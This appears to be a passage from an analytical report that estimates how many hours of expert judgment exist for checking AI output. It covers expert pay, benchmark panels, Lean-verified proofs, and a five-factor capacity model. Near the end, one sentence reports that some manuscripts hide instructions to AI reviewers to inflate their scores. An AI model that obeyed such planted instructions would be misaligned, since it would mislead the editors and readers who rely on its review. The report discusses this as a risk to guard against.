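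The micro1 study by Esposito and Zhang has the best available data on how scarcity affects pay. On average, the professionals in it earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main job. Those doing the hardest tasks with the scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, and those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. In law, the extra pay was concentrated in questions without a clear precedent. In medicine, it went to unusual cases that required combining different kinds of evidence.

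Hard tasks also take longer, but Esposito and Zhang found that the difference in pay remained large after they adjusted for completion time. They took this to mean that few people have the judgement such tasks require. That is probably part of the explanation, but freelancers may also want more money for irregular work that can end without notice. The average premium may also be smaller than it looks. American employers spend very roughly 40 cents on benefits for each dollar of wages, so if the comparison left benefits out, a freelancer earning 20% more per hour could be worse off than in their main job.

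The study also has ties to micro1, which sells access to experts and so benefits if customers believe that good ones are rare. Esposito is the company's chief economist, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Esposito*, but the study does not mention this. Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive, co-wrote the unpublished paper on which the pay data are based. The figures could still be correct, but an independent analysis of another company's pay records would be much stronger evidence.

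The same group has also argued that demand for this work will last. In the model of Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, people build up a stock of AI capability by writing rubrics, auditing outputs and handling exceptions. Part of the stock goes out of date each year as laws, software and customers' needs change, so somebody has to keep renewing it. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into this work is:

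share = γδ ÷ (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here δ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each year, γ measures how strongly the stock raises economic output, r is the interest rate and α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital. With invented values of 10% for δ, 0.07 for γ, 5% for r and one-third for α, the share is 0.007 ÷ (0.007 + 0.1), or 6.5%. Ansari and colleagues estimate it at 5% to 7%.

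Five percent of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would be 8 million people, nearly 500 times the 17,000 FTE that Mercor, Handshake and micro1 pay for worldwide. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model includes checking that ordinary companies do with their own staff. But demand lasts in the model because of two assumptions, that δ stays above zero and that people must do the renewing. If AI systems learned to update their own rubrics, the share could fall towards zero even in a changing world. Handshake is already developing an automatic grader, Gandalf, to reduce its dependence on human marking.

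The basic model also assumes that any worker can move freely into this work, so it cannot show whether there would be enough specialists to do the hardest part. A later version includes differences in ability, which explains why a rare specialist earns more than a generalist, but it does not estimate how many rare specialists exist.

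## Studies and proof checks in which experts judged AI work

In one 2026 study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours, or about ten hours each, judging comments that people and AI models had written about research papers. The expert panels behind well-known tests of AI range from a few dozen people to about a thousand, and their organisers rarely report how many hours the experts worked. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can now check even an enormous proof within a day, so people mostly need to confirm that it checked the right statement and work out what the result means. These cases show how long judging takes, but they are poor evidence of how many experts are available, because organisers choose the size of their panels.

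### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 comments

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can usefully criticise research. The journals' own reviewers and three AI models commented on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Scientists from each paper's subfield then judged whether each comment was correct, whether a correct comment mattered, and whether there was enough evidence for it.

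The panel had 23 faculty members, 7 research scientists, 6 postdocs and 9 doctoral students, from 25 institutions. Kim and colleagues recruited them by cold email between September 2025 and April 2026, sent each a list of ten papers, and asked which they felt qualified to judge. The scientists had at least a month to finish.

469 hours ÷ 45 scientists ≈ 10.4 hours each

469 hours ÷ 2,960 comments ≈ 9.5 minutes per comment

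A second scientist rated 908 of the comments, bringing the total to 3,868 ratings, at an average of 7.3 minutes each. That average presumably includes reading the paper, which typically had 8,500 words, so judging a single comment on an unfamiliar paper would take much longer. Time per paper is a more useful measure: the scientists completed 109 sets of ratings, which works out to 4.3 hours per set, although Kim and colleagues also give an average of about three hours per paper.

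About 36% of the ratings were of comments written by AI models, so if every rating took equally long, the scientists spent about 167 hours of this time judging AI work.

When two scientists rated the same comment, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and 60% of the time on how much it mattered, which had three possible answers. The scientists called most comments correct, so two people answering at random at the same rates would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for importance. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, which gives 0.82 and 0.44, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all answers are the same. On either measure, a single specialist's opinion of how much a comment matters is unreliable.

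The paper has 57 authors, which suggests that many of the scientists received authorship for their work. An AI company that wants its model's answers marked usually can't offer authorship.

### Panels behind tests of AI

OpenAI's HealthBench is one of the larger efforts in medicine. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician. They had trained in 26 specialties, an average of about ten physicians per specialty. Physicians also marked AI answers to check the automatic grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 of these marks. If each mark took two minutes, the marking took about 2,000 hours.

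Two to five physicians gave each of these verdicts, and they often disagreed. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others, and an AI grader scored 0.698 against the same physicians. That is a good reason to use the AI grader for routine marking, but it doesn't show that the grader is right when the physicians disagree.

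Some newer medical tests have fewer cases but more work in each. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases, and PhysicianBench, in which AI systems work with electronic health records. PhysicianBench has 670 separate checks but only 100 cases across 21 specialties, or fewer than five per specialty on average. *GAPS* (2025) argues that handwritten criteria cannot scale across specialties and proposes generating them from medical guidelines. But guidelines contain little about unusual cases, where a specialist's judgement is most useful.

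About 180 legal and finance professionals wrote the tasks and criteria for PRBench. Lawyers also contributed to GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, which required experts to have at least four years' experience. Its public part has 220 tasks, five per occupation. Experts ranked work without knowing whether a person or an AI model had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour on average, according to *GDPval* (2025). If three experts each compared one model's work with a person's on all 220 tasks, they would need more than 660 hours in total. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

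Nearly 1,000 people, mostly researchers, contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions, in return for authorship and a share of $500,000 in prizes. The large number of contributors did not make up for short checks, since reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than about five minutes. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers' own estimate was about 18%.

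More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. The problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and at least one other mathematician reviewed each one. A computer can check the solutions, so experts don't have to mark each new model's answers by hand. But this format excludes questions whose answer is a proof or an opinion about what matters.

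Smaller studies can use very little expert time. In *SurveyLens* (2026), 22 experts made 1,100 choices between pairs of AI-written literature surveys. The total workload was about 14 hours, so each choice took at most 46 seconds on average. Experts could compare outlines in that time, but not read two surveys and check their claims.

| What the expert judged | Study | Average time |
|---|---|---|
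| Which of two AI-written surveys is better | *SurveyLens* | At most 46 seconds |
| One comment on a research paper | Kim and colleagues | 7.3 minutes |
| Two or more pieces of professional work | *GDPval* | Over an hour |
| All the comments on one research paper | Kim and colleagues | 3 to 4.3 hours |

### Nine mathematicians and the unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above 0, which is more than the conjecture allows once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced that a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

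The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes nine mathematicians who verified, shortened and commented on the proof. Their accounts in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, suggest that they did different jobs. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew that kind of number theory, and he was soon convinced. Litt leaves it to others to judge the result's wider interest, since the problem is far from his specialty. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, who also know the number theory, had not come across the problem before.

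The proof therefore needed judges from two fields. Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom knew the history of the problem. Bloom judges a proof's importance by whether it teaches mathematicians something new about the problem, and he thinks this one does, with reservations. The disproof shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

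None of the nine says how many hours they spent in total. If each spent 40 hours checking, rewriting and commenting, the total would be 360 hours, but the true figure could be much lower. The mathematicians reduced the argument to a few pages, and Victor Wang writes that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Wood thinks that if somebody had assembled the same group to look for a counterexample, they could have found it themselves in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution.

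### What Lean checks and what people still check

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much reading Lean can save. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published only the Lean code and a four-page note, with no ordinary paper. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need 17,000 hours, or more than nine working years, to read all 17 million lines of code.

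Computers checked the entire Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that a separately written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Using several checkers reduces the risk that a bug in one lets a false step through.

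Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that had to be true:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is the same as that formal statement.
- The proof is valid.

Software can test the last three, but the first needs people who understand both Lean and the mathematics. For example, if someone wanted to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept an easy proof and the real problem would still be open.

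Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because it is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Less famous problems may not have a vetted statement. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 solutions in October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some of these checks should be short. For example, one major result about prime numbers has a nine-line statement that uses Mathlib's own definition. A statement that relies on many newly written definitions would take longer to check, because any of them could contain a mistake.

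Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that specialists in each subject guide the building of such libraries. Many later proofs can use each definition they check, so this may be a better use of their time than reading proofs one by one.

### Understanding a proof after Lean accepts it

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that quantum computers have no exponential advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof in November 2026. Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had found a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof passed a check in Lean. Four specialists who had settled a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and began writing a shorter version for experts,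 according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the shorter version was available. He co-wrote the conjecture, but he had not yet understood the proof and no longer considered himself an expert on the subject. He believed the proof because Lean had accepted it and other experts had worked through it. PSI had told him about it several weeks earlier, on condition that he keep it secret. The other experts may therefore have had much longer than two days to read it, and until the announcement PSI could use only judges it trusted to keep the secret.

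Most AI proofs have not been read so carefully. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving one of the conjectures involved. Lean had accepted the proof, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without an AI model's help.

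Qualified experts may also be too busy to check a proof. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of another of these results in 2016 and always meant to return to the problem. He received a write-up of the AI's proof a couple of days before he wrote *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, but had no time to look at it. He presumed it was correct, partly because he had heard of a Lean version.

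Before AI systems wrote proofs, authors normally took the time to understand their papers before showing them to anyone else. AGMAI, a group of mathematicians who advise on AI, warns in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that a person can now produce an argument with AI without being able to understand or verify it. Readers then have to do all the work of understanding it. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher who had one of his own open problems solved with AI doubts that people have enough capacity to understand all these proofs deeply. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which may persuade more specialists to spend time on those results.

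### Why panel sizes say little about supply

The 262 HealthBench physicians are about 0.002% of the world's 15.1 million doctors. This figure doesn't measure how many doctors would be willing to judge AI work, because OpenAI might have recruited 2,000 if it had wanted a larger test. OpenAI also asked nine mathematicians to comment on the unit distance proof, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes their paper as solicited by OpenAI. Their number reflects how many people OpenAI approached as well as how many were able to comment on the proof.

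To estimate willingness, an organiser would need to report how many qualified people it invited and how many finished. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists but do not report how many they emailed. The participation rate would be 10% if they had emailed 450 and 1% if they had emailed 4,500. Even a known rate would apply only to the request they made, since someone who agrees to ten hours of work once may refuse to do it every month.

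Their design also hides the subfields where experts are hardest to find, because they included a paper only if they had recruited a scientist who matched its subfield. *Bespoke* (2026) started with the material instead. It matched 25 reviewers to AI-generated lecture videos by topic and gave each reviewer no more than two hours of video. Few reviewers knew about energy, so only seven energy videos were reviewed, each by one person.

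## From headcounts to hours of expert judgment

Research-level specialists in the six fields could give perhaps 5.7 million hours a year to judging AI work, equal to about 3,200 people working full time. An average topic in mathematics would get about 390 of those hours. Both are middle estimates, and the mathematics figure could be as low as 14 hours or as high as 10,800. AI tools may help specialists judge more work per hour, but in a 2024 experiment on checking research, teams with an AI assistant were no faster than teams without one and found fewer serious errors.

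### Five factors

available hours a year = headcount × share at research level × share in the right subfield × participation rate × hours per participant

- **Headcount** here means the starting group, such as licensed doctors or researchers with doctorates. It has the best evidence, from registers, surveys and publication databases.
- **Share at research level** is the fraction who are research-level specialists. The evidence is indirect, such as how much time doctors spend on research.
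- **Share in the right subfield** is the fraction of those specialists who know the topic. Mathematics has the most detailed evidence, because its databases sort papers by topic.
- **Participation rate** is the fraction of the remaining people who do any judging of AI work in a given year. Nobody has measured it.
- **Hours per participant** is the time each of them gives in a year. For unpaid work, the closest evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers for journals.

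### How much judging specialists already do

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how long researchers spent on peer review in 2020. Journals published about 4.70 million articles that year. Aczel and colleagues assumed that these were 55% of the papers sent to reviewers, which means journals rejected another 3.85 million after review. They allowed three reviews for each accepted paper, two for each rejected one, and six hours per review:

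(4.70 million × 3) + (3.85 million × 2) ≈ 21.8 million reviews

21.8 million × 6 hours ≈ 131 million hours

Aczel and colleagues equate this total to almost 15,000 years of 24-hour days. At 1,800 working hours a year, it is about 73,000 FTE. The six-hour figure comes from a survey that asked reviewers about their most recent review. Other surveys gave 5 and 8.5 hours, which would put the total at 109 or 185 million hours. The estimate leaves out conference papers, which are especially important in computing.

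The average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year, which takes about 28 hours. Dividing 21.8 million reviews by 4.73 gives 4.6 million reviewers, a little under half of the roughly 9.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2020 (7.8 million in 2013, growing by 3.3% a year). In a survey described in *The political economy of academic publishing*, Austrian social scientists reported doing more, with an average of 7.55 reviews in 2019 at 7.35 hours each, or about 55 hours. They received 16.7 requests on average and completed about 45% of them.

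Specialists would have to fit this reviewing into an already full week. Professors in the United States expect to work roughly 50 hours a week, according to *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023). *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) divides a similar total into about 20 hours of research, 7 of raising money, and 24 of teaching, administration and other work. These figures are professors' expectations for the next five years, not records of hours worked. Over 46 working weeks, 50 hours a week comes to 2,300 hours, so 28 hours of reviewing is 1.2% of the year's work.

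That seems to leave room for more judging, but every extra hour has to come from something else. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026) cites an Elsevier survey in which only 45% of researchers felt they had enough time for research.

Researchers also turn down more review requests than they used to. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites data from a major journal submission system, where the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled. Even an exact doubling would have meant 44 acceptances in 2024 for every 43 in 2018, so the total amount of reviewing probably did not fall. The acceptance rate depends partly on how often editors ask, so it doesn't measure the share of people willing to review.

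### Estimates for six fields

The next table gives the values for the last three factors, which are the same in every field.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the right subfield | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Participation rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Hours per participant | 14 | 28 | 56 |

The 0.2% is the average share per topic in the mathematics subject list, which has 529 topics (1 ÷ 529). It suits other fields less well. Medicine in the United States has 127 certified specialties and subspecialties, which would give an average of 0.8%. In law, 0.2% of 12 million lawyers is 24,000, more than practise in all of Ireland, so a question about one branch of Irish law would have a far smaller pool.

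The participation rates are judgments based on peer review. The high value is close to the share of researchers who seem to review for journals. The middle value is half that, because judging AI work brings less professional credit and some specialists will refuse on principle. For hours, the middle value is the average reviewer's 28 and the high value is close to the Austrian figure.

The number of research-level specialists combines the first two factors.

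| Field | Headcount | Share at research level | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15.1 million doctors | 0.5% to 2.3% | 76,000 | 162,000 | 347,000 |
| Law | 12 million lawyers | 0.7% to 7% | 84,000 | 266,000 | 840,000 |
| Software | 19.6 million professionals | 0.2% to 4% | 34,000 | 165,000 | 800,000 |
| Biology | 382,000 to 1.1 million researchers | 20% to 100% | 76,000 | 289,000 | 1.1 million |
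| Chemistry | 116,000 to 504,000 researchers | 20% to 100% | 23,000 | 108,000 | 504,000 |
| Mathematics | 50,000 to 120,000 researchers | 20% to 100% | 10,000 | 35,000 | 120,000 |

For biology, chemistry and mathematics, the low value counts only the top 20% of researchers by output, and the high value counts all of them. For doctors, the low value counts those who spend more than half their time on research, and the high value counts those who spend more than a tenth. Each middle value is the geometric mean, the square root of low × high. This suits a calculation that multiplies its inputs, because the middle value is above the low value by the same factor as it is below the high one.

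Multiplying by the three shared factors gives the hours available each year.

| Field | One subfield, low | One subfield, middle | One subfield, high | Whole field, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 106 | 1,810 | 31,100 | 907,000 |
| Law | 118 | 2,980 | 75,300 | 1.49 million |
| Software | 48 | 1,850 | 71,700 | 924,000 |
| Biology | 106 | 3,240 | 98,600 | 1.62 million |
| Chemistry | 32 | 1,210 | 45,200 | 605,000 |
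| Mathematics | 14 | 392 | 10,800 | 196,000 |

For mathematics, the middle estimate works like this:

1. The geometric mean of 50,000 and 120,000 is about 77,000 established researchers.
2. About 45% of them (the geometric mean of 20% and 100%) are at research level, which leaves 35,000.
3. With 0.2% in the right topic, 70 people remain.
4. If 20% of those take part, there are 14 judges.
5. At 28 hours each, they provide 392 hours a year.

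The 70 people in step 3 are close to the earlier estimate of 65 active researchers in a number theory topic. Their 392 hours would cover about 65 six-hour reviews or ten week-long checks. In the low case, there is one person with 14 hours (50,000 × 20% × 0.1% × 10% × 14).

The whole-field estimates, which leave out the subfield step, add up to 5.7 million hours, about 4% of the time spent on peer review. Pay could raise the total a lot, because the 28-hour figure is for people who mostly work for free. Mercor alone bought about 4.5 million hours in the first half of 2026, though not all from research-level specialists.

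### How errors combine

If each of five factors could be anywhere from half to double its stated value, the highest possible product is 1,024 times the lowest (4⁵). The product reaches either extreme only if all five errors are as large as possible and in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent.

For independent errors, the usual method is to take the logarithm of each factor, which turns the multiplication into addition, and then combine the errors as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose each factor has a 95% chance of being between half and double its stated value, with a bell curve of errors on the logarithmic scale. Then the product has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 4.7 of the estimate in either direction:

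2^√5 ≈ 4.7

That is a 22-fold range instead of a 1,024-fold one. For the mathematics topic, the same method narrows the range from 14–10,800 hours to about 90–1,800 hours. The method treats the low and high values as 95% limits, which is generous for values that are partly guesses.

The errors are correlated, and some offset each other. The true headcount in mathematics may be near 120,000 because the total includes many people with thin research records. In that case, a smaller share of them would be at research level, so a high headcount and a high share are unlikely to occur together. Other errors reinforce each other. Better pay would raise both the participation rate and the hours per participant, while too many dull requests would lower both.

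The most expert people may also have the least time. *The European research elite* (2025) compares highly productive academics with their colleagues in 11 countries. In Norway, the top group spent 8.8 hours a week on administration and service, compared with 4.7 for the others, but the differences in the United Kingdom and Portugal were small enough to be due to chance. *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) estimates that graduate students and postdocs in physics spend 70% to 90% of their time on research, while associate and full professors generally spend 30% to 60%.

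An average participation rate can therefore be misleading when a result needs a leading expert. Suppose 5% of the 20 leading experts in a topic would take part, along with 26% of the other 50 specialists. Only 1 leading expert would be available, but the average rate of 20% would suggest 4.

### Why hours stay in their field

Adding the six fields' hours together can overstate how much expert judgment is available, because specialists can judge only work they understand. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and that a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. The 1.6 million hours in biology can't be used to check a backlog of proofs in number theory. A developer can move money between fields, but retraining a biologist as a number theorist may take years.

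Unused hours do not carry over from one year to the next. If nobody asks the 14 willing judges in a topic for help this year, they will not have 784 hours next year. A company that releases a hundred results in a topic at once may have to wait for them to be judged, even though the topic's judges had spare time for years beforehand.

### The case that AI help multiplies capacity

An AI tool lets specialists judge more papers only if it saves them more time than they spend checking its work. Suppose judging a paper takes 10 hours and the tool can do six hours of that work. If checking the tool's work takes two hours, the specialist spends six hours per paper and can judge about 1.7 times as many. If checking takes seven hours, she spends 11 hours per paper, one more than she would without the tool.

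*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper using the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose extra tests of the findings. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned teams to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as an assistant, or to let ChatGPT lead. Teams led by ChatGPT could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

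| Result | No AI | AI assistant | AI in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

If an AI system reproduced even 37% of papers without human help, people would have to reproduce only the other 63%, and the same hours would cover 1.6 times as many papers (1 ÷ 0.63). Relying on AI is fairly safe for reproduction, because anyone can see whether the numbers match. The savings could be large, since reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes an automated system for the job.

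The experiment, run from February to November 2024, also used models far weaker than current ones (GPT-4 and GPT-4o). Brodeur and colleagues regard the AI-led result as a lower bound. Newer systems can work through files and fix failed runs on their own, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports success at the same kind of task.

Better models should also need less checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies a theory of how long to keep searching for something hidden. A person checks an AI's answer until the remaining risk of an error is too low to justify more checking, and the time this takes depends on the logarithm of the AI's error rate. If the acceptable risk is 1%, reducing the AI's error rate from 16% to 4% halves the checking time, because ln 4 is half of ln 16. The final answers are no more reliable, since the person still stops at a 1% risk.

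### The case that AI help adds checking

The teams with an AI assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI, even though they had experts, data and a capable tool. The difference in major errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in time could be. Perhaps people search less carefully when a tool has already checked the work. Better tools would find more errors, but people might then check even less.

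Participants who had used the AI assistant later said that it sped things up, although their teams were no faster on average. That is a reason for caution about surveys in which people estimate their own time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who save time with AI report saving nearly seven hours a week. The study surveyed 637 scientists, all in the United States or the United Kingdom, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI products, led the study.

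About 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If they save the average seven hours a week, they spend at least 1.75 hours a week checking, or 80 hours over 46 weeks. That is nearly three times as long as the average reviewer spends on other people's papers. Most of them still save time overall, but they mainly use it to do more research, which other people then have to judge. Codreanu and colleagues also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

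The most expert people may do much of this checking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. These figures exclude any checking the scientists did outside the chat, so the real burden could be higher.

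Working in a group does not necessarily help. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that used several AI tools to write a research paper against a deadline. The tools produced material faster than the teams could assess it together, and working in private AI sessions made it harder for people to understand what their colleagues had done.

A specialist who relies on an AI review may also need to check that nobody has manipulated it, because authors can try to fool AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and records. It cites public manuscripts that contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and experiments in which authors improved their scores without improving the evidence.

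### When cheaper research reduces the supply of judges

The participation rate may depend on how AI changes research. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, the economist Peter Achim models journal reviewers who volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more scientific knowledge. Editors cannot directly observe a submission's quality, so they judge it partly by its scope, because ambitious projects used to be hard for weak researchers to produce. AI makes such projects easier, so weak researchers can more easily imitate strong ones.

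Editors can respond by demanding even broader projects, but those take longer to review. They may also have to give weak papers more attention and strong papers less, to reduce the reward for imitating strong work. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge, and reviewers offer fewer hours. Beyond some point, making papers easier to produce stops increasing the supply of reviewing time and may reduce it, even if editors make the best possible choices. If editors could see quality directly, easier production would never reduce the supply and could increase it.

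The model is theoretical, and the invitation data do not yet show a fall in total reviewing. AI companies, unlike journals, can also pay specialists, which gives them a reason to take part even when the work is dull. But the model suggests that developers should remove weak results before asking specialists to review the rest. Better screening lets reviewers establish more in each hour, and in the model they respond by offering more time.

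Even much better tools may not keep up for long if the amount of work keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, treats the reviewing load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling reviewing capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). This growth rate is plausible for some publishers, since submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025. Naito's argument does not cover work that a machine can check, such as a proof in Lean.

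In the mathematics topic with 392 available hours, judging 33 AI results a year at six hours each would take about half the time. At 30% annual growth, the results would take all of it within 2.6 years. A tool that halved the time per result would delay that by another 2.6 years. Specialists could keep up indefinitely only if tools cut the time per result by about 23% every year (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3), or if available hours grew as fast as the number of results.
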